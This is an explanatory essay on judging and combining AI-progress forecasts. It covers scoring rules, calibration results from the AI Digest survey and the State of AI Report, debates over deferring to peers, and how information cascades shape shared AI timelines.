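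The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For these three forecasts it is

$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question gives a score of 0.25. The median respondent did slightly worse than that, despite giving the correct outcome more than a 50 percent chance on two of the three questions.

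The logarithmic score, or log loss, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$-\frac{\ln 0.60 + \ln 0.30 + \ln 0.65}{3} \approx 0.72$$

Lower is again better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.69.

Under both rules, people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, if a person believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. Both rules also give better scores to people who can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

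The Brier score and the log score differ most in how they treat near-certainty. A wrong forecast at 99 percent is penalized about 1.5 times as much as a wrong forecast at 80 percent under the Brier score, and 2.9 times as much under the log score. The Brier penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit.

Carlini used the log score in an online game in which players estimated whether GPT-4 could do each of 28 tasks, such as finding the best move in tic-tac-toe. One player was at least 99.9 percent sure of 13 answers, and the three of those that were wrong made up 60 percent of the player's total loss. The player's average loss was 1.23 over all 28 questions and 0.55 over the other 25, compared with 0.69 for answering 50 percent every time. The other players' average loss was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. Most of them may still have done better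 than 50-50, because one wrong answer given with 99.9 percent confidence adds as much loss as ten answers of 50 percent.

The simplest measure of calibration for forecasts given as ranges is interval coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. In the AI Digest survey, 111 people gave a usable 80 percent range for AI companies' revenue, and 64 of those ranges contained the actual figure. That is a coverage of 58 percent, whereas well-calibrated ranges would have a coverage of about 80 percent.

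Coverage rewards honest ranges but doesn't account for their width. A person could achieve exactly 80 percent by giving four ranges so wide that they can't miss and a fifth that is certain to be wrong. A stricter measure is the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty for a miss, so lower scores are better. For an 80 percent range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the range and the true value. The best result on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent. A range of 70 to 90 would have had an interval score of 20, while a range of 84 to 92 would have had 8 + 31 = 39.

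### A record without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate was 48 percent, or 57 percent counting partial hits as half.

Neither figure measures calibration, because the predictions were given without probabilities. 33 hits is almost exactly what the authors should have expected if they thought each prediction was about 50 percent likely, but if they thought each was 70 percent likely, they should have expected about 48 and were badly overconfident.

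A forecaster can also raise their hit rate by choosing easier predictions. The authors say that a forecaster who predicted nothing unusual would score well but readers would learn nothing, so they prefer to predict unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A 48 percent hit rate would be impressive if those events usually had a one in five chance of happening, but nobody has estimated their chances.

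Partial hits add more uncertainty. Of the ten predictions the State of AI Report made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the hit rate is 20 percent if partial hits count as misses and 45 percent if they count as half. The report counted one prediction, that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections, as a partial hit before the November elections had taken place. The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for every verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial ones.

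They found that their failed predictions were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but chips were central to US export controls by 2022. Giving probabilities for several deadlines would have captured this difference better. Someone who gave the event a 30 percent chance within one year and 70 percent within four would have had a Brier score of 0.09 on each question.

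The authors also break down the 2018–2024 predictions by topic. With half credit, they scored 75 percent on the AI industry but only 38 percent each on geopolitics and investment, and they concluded that they were better at predicting technology companies than governments and dealmakers. That may be right, but they made only four predictions on each of the two weaker topics, so changing one miss to a hit would have raised that topic's score from 38 to 63 percent.

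### How little five outcomes show

Suppose a person makes five independent predictions at 80 percent each. If each really has a probability *p* of coming true, the chance that at least four do is

$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

A well-calibrated forecaster who makes five independent predictions at 80 percent confidence has a 74 percent chance of getting at least four right. An overconfident forecaster, whose 80 percent predictions come true only 60 percent of the time, has a 34 percent chance. Getting four or five right is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely for the well-calibrated forecaster. The well-calibrated forecaster also has a 26 percent chance of getting three or fewer right and looking overconfident through bad luck.

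A record of 20 predictions is much more informative if all of them were made at about 80 percent confidence. The well-calibrated forecaster gets at least 16 right 63 percent of the time, while the overconfident one does so only 5 percent of the time. But a person who has made 20 predictions at confidence levels from 55 to 95 percent may have only four or five near each level.

AI forecasts are weaker evidence than these numbers suggest because, as with the claims in a scenario, one surprise can decide whether many of them are right. The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and OpenAI announced o3 during that time. The announcement sharply raised the best scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Someone who had predicted slow progress on both would have been wrong twice for the same reason.

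In the extreme case, all five predictions depend on the same thing and come true or fail together. The sound forecaster then gets all five right 80 percent of the time and the overconfident one 60 percent, so the sound forecaster is only 1.3 times as likely to have a perfect record. If the predictions were independent, the sound forecaster would be 4.2 times as likely to have one. Adding more benchmarks for the same year does little to help tell the two apart. Forecasts covering several years, or subjects as different as benchmark scores and public opinion, give a better test.

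### Ranges too narrow for any outcome

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, checked for overconfidence before the outcomes were known by examining how the 90 percent ranges in his survey about 2027 and 2030 overlapped. One question asked what share of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. He observed that at most half of the respondents' ranges can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

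Four people might give 10–30, 20–40, 50–70 and 60–90 percent as their 90 percent ranges. A result of 25 percent would fall inside the first two ranges and a result of 65 percent inside the last two, but no result would fall inside more than two. So even before the result is known, the share of ranges that contain it can't exceed 50 percent. If the respondents' 90 percent ranges were well calibrated, about nine in ten would contain the result on average. Anyone who was very unsure could have answered 0–100 percent.

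A low ceiling on one question wouldn't show that a particular person was overconfident, since even a well-calibrated person's 90 percent ranges miss one time in ten. But Carlini reports that the ranges were too narrow on every question, so an unlucky choice of question can't explain the result. He saw the same overconfidence in people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who think language models will never be useful.

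Part of the disagreement may come from the question's wording. If some respondents imagined a weekly online contest and others an international final, two ranges that don't overlap could both be reasonable. People may also avoid answering 0–100 because it seems unhelpful, even when it reflects what they believe. The ranges would still be poor guides to what will happen, but partly because of how people answer surveys rather than how certain they feel.

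Carlini wrote that it was too early to grade the answers, and 2027, the first year the questions cover, hasn't begun.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

The forecasts in AI Digest's survey can be compared with outcomes. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, so they were already following AI closely. About 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

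The table combines the results that Epoch AI published. The last column covers only people who chose to give an 80 percent range.

| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
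| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% |

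The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and its largest benchmark error was 20 points on Cybench. The few dozen people who explained their answers gave two main reasons for their low Cybench forecasts. Some relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard and did not extend the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

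Some people forecast impossibly high scores on RE-Bench, above 1.82, which is the average of the tasks' estimated maximum scores. Epoch suspects that they hadn't considered the limit.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The outdated starting value that misled Cotra explains only part of the error, because respondents often expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated the rise in public concern, with a median forecast of about 1.6 percentage points against an actual rise of about 0.2.

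People with short timelines scored about the same on the five benchmarks as people with longer ones. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39 percent of the time.

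The difference is small partly because timelines depend on more than benchmarks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, largely because Erdil thinks benchmark progress is weaker evidence about its arrival than Lifland does. Settling that disagreement would take evidence about AI's effects on real work, which a year of benchmark results can't provide.

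The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The AI Digest respondents had unusually high expectations of AI, yet their median forecast was also too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only trivially on two of them. The two groups answered different questions over different periods, so their errors don't show which group forecast better.

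People can disagree about what a panel's answers mean. According to the summary in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A commenter who had looked at the relevant parts of the underlying report disagreed with this summary and saw a realistic chance that it had misreported the answers. Anyone grading those probabilities would first have to settle whether the summary was accurate.

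### The median and the people behind it

A group's median forecast can be accurate even when its members are poorly calibrated. Suppose half of a group gives a range of 20–25 percent and the other half gives 55–60 percent. If the true value is 40 percent, the midpoint between the two ranges is exactly right, but neither range contains it.

The survey shows a milder version of this. The FrontierMath median was off by less than a point, but 23.5 percent of people's 80 percent ranges missed the result. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was off by seven points, but only 13 percent of the ranges missed. The FrontierMath median also combined errors in opposite directions. It was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards. With a different mix of early and late answers, the overall median would have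 been less accurate.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar success for a group of 352 experts surveyed in 2016. The group's combined 90 percent ranges for when AI would reach various milestones had been wrong only once, about the video game Angry Birds. Combining the views of people who disagree usually produces a wider range than most of them would give alone, so the group's range can be well calibrated even if many members are overconfident.

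Across all seven questions in the AI Digest table, 702 of the 906 ranges, or 77 percent, contained the outcome. That is close to the 80 percent expected of well-calibrated ranges, and much better than Carlini's results would suggest. But the ranges were somewhat too wide on three benchmarks and much too narrow on revenue, and these errors partly offset each other in the total. The 906 ranges are also not independent tests, because there were only seven outcomes.

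Only 35 to 39 percent of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may also have been unusually careful people. The survey covered about a year ahead, while Carlini's covered events two to five years away, which are harder to predict. So the survey gives some evidence that people who follow AI closely can judge their uncertainty about next year's benchmark scores, but little evidence about how well calibrated they are on when AGI will arrive.

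A high rank also doesn't show good calibration, because it means only that most other respondents did worse. Cotra came third in the survey despite predicting far too little revenue.

### Using one's own score

A person with few resolved forecasts should correct their stated probabilities only slightly. One way is to treat a stated 80 percent as if it came from 20 earlier predictions, 16 of them right, and then add the new results. If three of the next five 80 percent predictions come true, the corrected figure is 19 out of 25, or 76 percent. If 12 of the next 20 come true, it is 28 out of 40, or 70 percent. Starting with 20 is a judgement, and someone with no forecasting experience might start with fewer.

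The right correction also depends on the direction of a forecaster's past errors. If the true values fall above and below their ranges about equally often, the ranges need to be wider, and if most of the misses are on one side, the central estimate needs to move as well. The correction should apply only to similar forecasts, since the same person can underestimate revenue and overestimate benchmark results, as Cotra did.

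It is harder to decide what a year of results implies for an AGI date. Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024) gave a median date of the end of 2027 for AI that could do 95 percent of the remote work that existed in 2022. It also predicted a score of about 85 percent on SWE-bench by the end of June 2025. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was then about ten points below that prediction, and it was still under 85 percent at the end of the year.

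In November 2025 Jurkovic said his median was closer to 2030, and in February 2026 he put it at the end of 2029. He explained that his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and that the progress AI did make had less effect on adoption and the pace of AI research than he expected.

The benchmark miss alone would hardly justify a two-year change. Suppose Jurkovic had given the 85 percent score a 60 percent chance if AGI was coming by 2027, and a 40 percent chance otherwise. Missing it would then lower his probability of AGI by 2027 from 50 to 40 percent. If he gave AGI another 10 percent chance of arriving in 2028, his median would move by only one year. He had also written in 2024 that meeting his benchmark predictions would not be strong evidence for a three-year timeline, because benchmark results were so weakly connected to real-world effects. His observation about those effects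 was therefore the better reason to revise.

He reversed the change on 17 November 2026, when he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that moved his median back to around the end of 2027. He gave METR's report on Anthropic as the main reason. METR estimated that benchmark progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. In February he had moved his date later partly because AI was speeding up research less than he expected, so evidence of a large speed-up was a good reason to move it earlier. But the evidence comes from one company, and METR noted that much of the material it saw but couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations.

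However, the two medians may not be directly comparable, because the November date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition missing from his February note. In December 2024 he put his median for superintelligence at around mid-2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts it at perhaps early 2028, but assumes no intervention to slow AI down. Some of the apparent change in his views could therefore come from leaving out those delays. If he keeps a separate probability for a deliberate slowdown, he will be able to tell at the end of 2027 whether he misjudged the pace of the technology or the chance of a slowdown.

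## How much should another person's forecast move yours?

Jurkovic moved his median back to 2027 mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. His change of mind gave new information to people who had not seen the report. But anyone who had already read it and adjusted their own dates would count it twice if they moved them again because Jurkovic had.

Another person's forecast is evidence to the extent that they have information or skill that the listener lacks. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates the two with the example of a weather forecaster. A listener who trusts both her data and her judgement should adopt her 60 percent chance of rain. If the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds, they should ask what she would say if she knew. If she is drunk, her judgement deserves little trust even if she has all the data. In AI, an employee who has used an unreleased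 model has extra information, while someone with a long record of scored forecasts may be better at weighing public evidence.

### Adding up evidence

Suppose Carla, Dev and Emma all start with a 10 percent probability that AI research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2028. After each looks into it, Carla reaches 20 percent, and Dev and Emma reach 30 percent. Converting each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), makes their findings easier to combine, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

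| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 10% | 1:9 | −2.20 | |
| Carla | 20% | 1:4 | −1.39 | +0.81 |
| Dev | 30% | 3:7 | −0.85 | +1.35 |
| Emma | 30% | 3:7 | −0.85 | +1.35 |

If *L*₀ is the log-odds of the shared starting point and *L*ᵢ is each person's log-odds now, the combined figure is

$$L = L_0 + \sum_i (L_i - L_0)$$

If the three found entirely separate evidence, the total is −2.20 + 0.81 + 1.35 + 1.35 = 1.31, or a probability of about 79 percent. This is far above anyone's own forecast because each of them has evidence the others haven't yet counted. If Dev and Emma both relied on the same report, it should count only once, and the combined probability is about 49 percent. If all three relied on the same evidence, their forecasts differ only in how they read it, so the terms shouldn't be added, and a sensible compromise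 lies between 20 and 30 percent.

The answer also depends on the starting point. If all three had begun at 25 percent, Dev and Emma would have found only weak evidence for automation, and Carla some evidence against it. Combining their findings, if independent, would then give 29 percent instead of 79. Nobody can look up the right starting probability for an event like this, so a forecaster learns more by asking others what changed their minds than by collecting their current numbers.

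### Ten forecasters who count as fewer than two

Most forecasters share some but not all of their evidence, so their opinions need the same discount as the overlapping claims in a scenario. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, they count for as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 count for about 1.6. A hundred count for hardly more, because the figure cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

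According to *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), when forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, the average of ten guesses has about a third of one person's typical error, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten guesses reduces the error by only 20 percent, and averaging a hundred reduces it by 22 percent. Two forecasters who work from unrelated evidence are therefore more useful than a hundred whose errors are this correlated.

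Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, so 0.6 is only an illustration. But the correlation is unlikely to be low, because many forecasters study the same METR chart and the same few benchmarks.

### Can honest people agree to disagree?

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities and update perfectly on their evidence cannot disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. This means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. In practice, they also have to report their probabilities honestly.

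Suppose Carla and Dev know that they both started at 10 percent and that their evidence is independent. When Carla announces 20 percent and Dev announces 30, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must be, and both move to 49 percent, which is higher than either forecast. Yudkowsky points out that ideal reasoners reach agreement without aiming for it, because each is only trying to find the truth.

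Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to less demanding conditions. If two people with the same starting probabilities keep disagreeing, at least one has made a mistake.

People who forecast AI often start from different probabilities. If one person starts at 10 percent and another at 50, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't, they will move to 25 and 75 percent. They can stay there without either having made an error. Lifland and Erdil still differ by decades, although it is publicly known that they disagree mainly about how much benchmark progress shows. The theorem implies that they don't meet all its conditions, but it doesn't show which of them should change their forecast.

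### Splitting the difference

Elga defends the equal-weight view, and the philosopher David Christensen leans towards it. On this view, when you disagree with a peer, you should give both conclusions the same weight. Someone is your peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you would have expected the two of you to be equally likely to be right if you disagreed.

In his main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70 percent confident of being right each time they disagreed, that friend would eventually conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes. This is absurd, because merely comparing answers can't show who is the better judge. AI forecasters can easily make the same mistake, since people who argue about 2040 have years to wait for a result and may come to distrust the other side only because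 it keeps disagreeing.

In Christensen's example of a restaurant bill, your share of a modest dinner comes to $28 by your sums and $280 by your friend's. You should surely trust your own answer more, which seems to count against equal weight. Elga agrees that you should trust it more, because you would have said beforehand that an absurd-looking answer was probably wrong. But you lose that reason if your friend finds your answer just as absurd and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes. People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 often find each other's dates equally absurd.

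Elga thinks real disputes are seldom between peers. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the care of dying patients. Each thinks the other is wrong about these related questions, and so expects them to be wrong about abortion too. Similarly, someone who forecasts 2028 for advanced AI and someone who forecasts 2060 probably also disagree about whether benchmarks reflect useful work and how quickly companies will adopt AI. On Elga's view, neither has to change their forecast much.

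This makes the view easier to accept but less useful. Forecasters will mostly accept as peers people who share their assumptions, and agreement from those people adds the least because their errors are the most correlated with the forecaster's own. Elga does say that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

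Some evidence about skill doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions. In the AI Digest survey, people with short timelines and people with long ones predicted benchmark scores about equally well. They should therefore treat each other as peers on next year's scores, but not necessarily on the date of AGI, because they disagree about what the scores imply.

Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that splitting the difference ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 30 percent, but two peers misread it and come up with 70 and 90. They meet, split the difference and settle on 80. On the equal-weight view this is reasonable, even though neither peer had a good reason for such a high figure before or after they met.

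When Barnett bet on the MATH benchmark, he took other people's word for how hard it was. Asking more people who hadn't looked at the problems would only have made him more confident in the wrong answer.

Under the alternative Kelly calls the Total Evidence View, a person should weigh the original evidence together with what others have concluded from it. A mathematician with a correct proof, for example, should become less certain of it if every colleague independently rejects it. Kelly treats an opinion like an instrument reading. If a colleague and a machine are both right about rain 70 percent of the time, their forecasts deserve the same weight, but neither should override all the other evidence.

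He also argues that the equal-weight view requires each body of evidence to support exactly one reasonable probability. If the evidence supports a range, two people whose forecasts fall within it need not move. The evidence about AI seems to support a range. Cotra's time-horizon forecast varied more than threefold depending on which years she used to measure growth, and there is no rule for choosing the years.

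Kelly's advice is hard to follow because a person who has misread the evidence can feel as sure as one who has read it correctly. The advice works best when forecasters can check the reasons, as they could with MATH. They have less excuse for favouring their own reading on questions where they can't, such as how quickly AI research will speed up once AI does most of it.

### How modest should a forecaster be?

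Lewis argues for more deference. He says people should give their own conviction no more weight than any one peer's, and much less weight than the convictions of people who know more.

In Lewis's example, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. They are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's arguments. An outsider who knows only this should say 60 percent. Over 10,000 such trees, the outsider would do better this way than by favouring either of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too. Adam might want to give extra weight to the shape of the leaves, but he already took that into account when he reached 80 percent, so he would be counting it twice. This is a good answer to Kelly when nobody can tell whose reading of the evidence is better, but not when one of them can look the tree up.

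Lewis's rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Anyone who dismisses the experts has to explain why their own judgment would be better. For example, AI companies' staff profit from excitement about AI, which is a reason to trust their forecasts less, but it doesn't show that an outsider who has never used the unreleased models would be more accurate.

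It is hard even to say who the experts on AI timelines are. The candidates include machine-learning researchers, company staff, economists and people with good forecasting records. Lewis acknowledges this kind of problem with an example from the early 1940s. Asked whether a vastly more powerful explosive was coming, specialists in explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes.

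Even within one group, forecasters can disagree widely. In a large survey of AI researchers, last run in 2023, a quarter gave less than a 1 percent chance that it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. By Lewis's rule, a person should therefore treat a very wide range of dates as plausible, which is useful guidance even though it doesn't produce a single year.

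For such cases he suggests that people work out for themselves how the parts of a question fit together but defer to specialists on each part. Someone forecasting AI could use their own model to combine an engineer's estimate of how fast companies can build data centres with an economist's estimate of how fast firms will adopt AI.

Lewis reports that few people, even among philosophers who study disagreement, accept modesty as strong as his, so by his own rule he should give up strong modesty. He makes an exception for rules about modesty and admits that this is inelegant.

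Yudkowsky rejects modesty as a general rule. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he uses "modest epistemology" for arguments such as the one that critics of the Bank of Japan should assume its economists know something the critics have missed. He argues that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. Because many dreamers believe they are awake, someone who ignored everything about their experience except their belief that they are awake would have to put the chance that they are asleep at about one in three. Similarly, a forecaster who has tracked their accuracy for years should use that record instead of assuming they are as accurate as the average person who thinks they forecast well.

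He does defer to particular people who have earned it. He once spent about two months writing a lesson plan, though his colleague Anna Salamon thought they should improvise instead, and the plan failed. She had heard his reasons and still disagreed, while his usual ways of judging who was right had suggested that he was. Afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her, especially once she had heard his reasons.

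AI forecasters seldom get such lessons. Yudkowsky and Christiano waited almost four years for the result of their Olympiad disagreement, and the result showed little about whose judgement was better. Most AI forecasters have even less of a track record to justify overruling others. Until they have one, they have little reason to give a range of dates much narrower than the spread of forecasts among well-informed people.

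Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if its advocates outperformed other people. Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that they might, because a careful average of forecasts beats almost every individual. But the average is only that good because forecasters do their own work. Similarly, traders who look for mistakes in a market's prices make those prices more accurate, even if most of them would have earned more by trusting the market.

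### Keeping two numbers

A forecaster can contribute original work and still defer to others by keeping two numbers: an independent impression, formed before factoring in other people's opinions, and an all-things-considered view, which takes them into account. Lewis calls these "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The idea came up early on the blog Overcoming Bias, where, according to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a commenter named Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for the first.

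He shows what goes wrong when people report only the forecast they reach after considering others' views. Adam still says 80 percent, but Beatrice has moved from 40 to 60 after hearing his view. Charlie reaches 40 percent on his own, then averages all three figures and gets 60. If Beatrice had reported her original 40, he would have got 53. Charlie's average counts Adam's opinion one and a half times, and nobody can tell this from the reported figures.

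Lewis therefore gives the same advice as Aird, which is to report your independent impression but act on your all-things-considered view. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks that economists should reach their own conclusions about how the economy works, but that an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy.

A commenter on *Independent impressions* argued that people should often follow their own impression in choosing research and careers too. The commenter gave three reasons: if everyone acts on the same all-things-considered view, too many may prepare for the single most likely future; people understand their own reasons in more detail; and they may work harder on a plan they find convincing. Aird accepted the last two reasons but not the first, replying that people differ in what they are good at and that a group can spread its work across several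 futures without each member ignoring the others' views. His reply is more convincing for a group that coordinates than for people who don't know what others are working on.

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster gave about a 25 percent chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50 percent within five. They usually state figures close to their own view, so that people who defer to them aren't deferring to opinions they took from others. Taking other experts into account makes their range a bit wider and their median somewhat later, but it also raises their probability of very early dates. They said their own view is hard to separate fully from other people's, because it rests on conversations with many of them.

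Deferring to other forecasters can make early dates more likely and still move your median later. Averaging a few hypothetical forecasts shows how.

| | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Own impression | 5% | 50% |
| Someone who expects faster progress | 20% | 80% |
| Someone who expects slower progress | 1% | 15% |
| Average of the three | 9% | 48% |

The chance of arrival within a year nearly doubles, while the median moves slightly beyond five years. A person deciding whether to start a five-year degree should use the bottom row. In a discussion with other forecasters, they should give the top row and say it is their own impression.

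## What goes wrong when forecasters update on each other by reflex?

Reflexive updating means changing a forecast because others changed theirs, without asking what new evidence their change reflects. It does little harm when one person does it, but when many do, a group can become confident in a view based on what its first few members happened to know.

### How a cascade starts

Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) produced cascades with two urns. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, while urn B held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Each participant in turn drew a ball from it in private, put the ball back and announced a guess about which urn it was. Participants heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the earlier balls, and they earned money for a correct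 guess.

Suppose the first two people each draw an *a* and say "A". The third draws a *b*. Two *a* balls against one *b* still make urn A twice as likely as urn B, so the third person should also say "A". They would have said the same after drawing an *a*, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third guess and faces the same choice. Everyone after that also says "A" whatever they draw, so the group never learns what anyone after the second person drew.

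None of these people has made a mistake, since each is more likely to be right by following the others than by trusting one ball. But the group does much worse than it could. The first two guesses are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again (assuming that people whose evidence is evenly balanced go by their own ball). A hundred people guessing in turn would therefore settle on the wrong urn one time in five, about as often as a majority of five people who guessed independently. If the hundred showed each other their balls, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

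In the laboratory, cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made following them the rational choice.

Cascades can also collapse quickly because they rest on little evidence. Even after a hundred people have said "A", showing everyone three *b* balls is enough to make urn B the better guess.

Unlike the people in the experiment, AI forecasters can announce probabilities. If the third person had said "67 percent A", the fourth could have worked out that they drew a *b*, because an *a* would have raised their estimate to 89 percent. This works only when listeners know the forecaster's starting estimate and whose opinions the number already includes, and people seldom mention either.

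### When listening to others helps

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested a milder form of influence. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border, and had them answer each question five times. Some students saw other people's answers between rounds. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that if a group's initial estimates are biased, people who move towards the most common answers can seem to agree on a value that is far from the truth.

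Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a more encouraging result in a 2017 experiment with over 1,300 people. When each person saw only a few others' answers and nobody was better connected than anyone else, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their estimates. People whose first answers were accurate tended to change them less, so the others moved towards them. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not that made the average more accurate.

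Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain such conflicting results. They found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how centralised the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. So there is no general answer to whether forecasters should look at each other's numbers.

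Updating on each other probably helps people forecasting AI timelines less than it helped Becker's groups, for two reasons. People who know roughly how long a border is have good reason to stick to their answer, but a person who won't move from 2030 for AGI may just be stubborn. Influence over timelines also seems fairly centralised.

### Whom people follow

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). The most common answers were the respondents themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest. Weighting first choices above third choices changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

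Even this short list overstates the variety of opinion. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments.

The survey was open to anyone who saw the post advertising it, so the respondents may not be typical even of the two forums' users. They gave only a ranking, so we can't tell whether someone gives Cotra's view nearly all the weight or only slightly more than the next person's. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought makes an impression independent. A commenter suspected that people like to claim views of their own, and suggested reading the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later admitted they had probably named themselves even though their view came largely from the people around them. The results are also four years old, so they are better evidence that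 influence can be concentrated than of who has it now.

When the survey opened, Sam Clarke wrote in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that he suspected people were treating each other's timelines as independent when nearly all of them came from the same ten or so people. If so, hearing one view repeatedly would make everyone too confident, and groups of friends would settle on similar dates for no good reason. People who never discuss how they defer also have no occasion to notice that they are doing it badly. Clarke recommends saying where a number comes from. For example, someone might say they spent half an hour putting their own figures into Cotra's model and got 2030, but can't vouch for the model's assumptions.

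A reader of the post gave an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people had told them that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When the reader asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Following Hassabis was reasonable in this case, but the dozen opinions added little evidence beyond his own.

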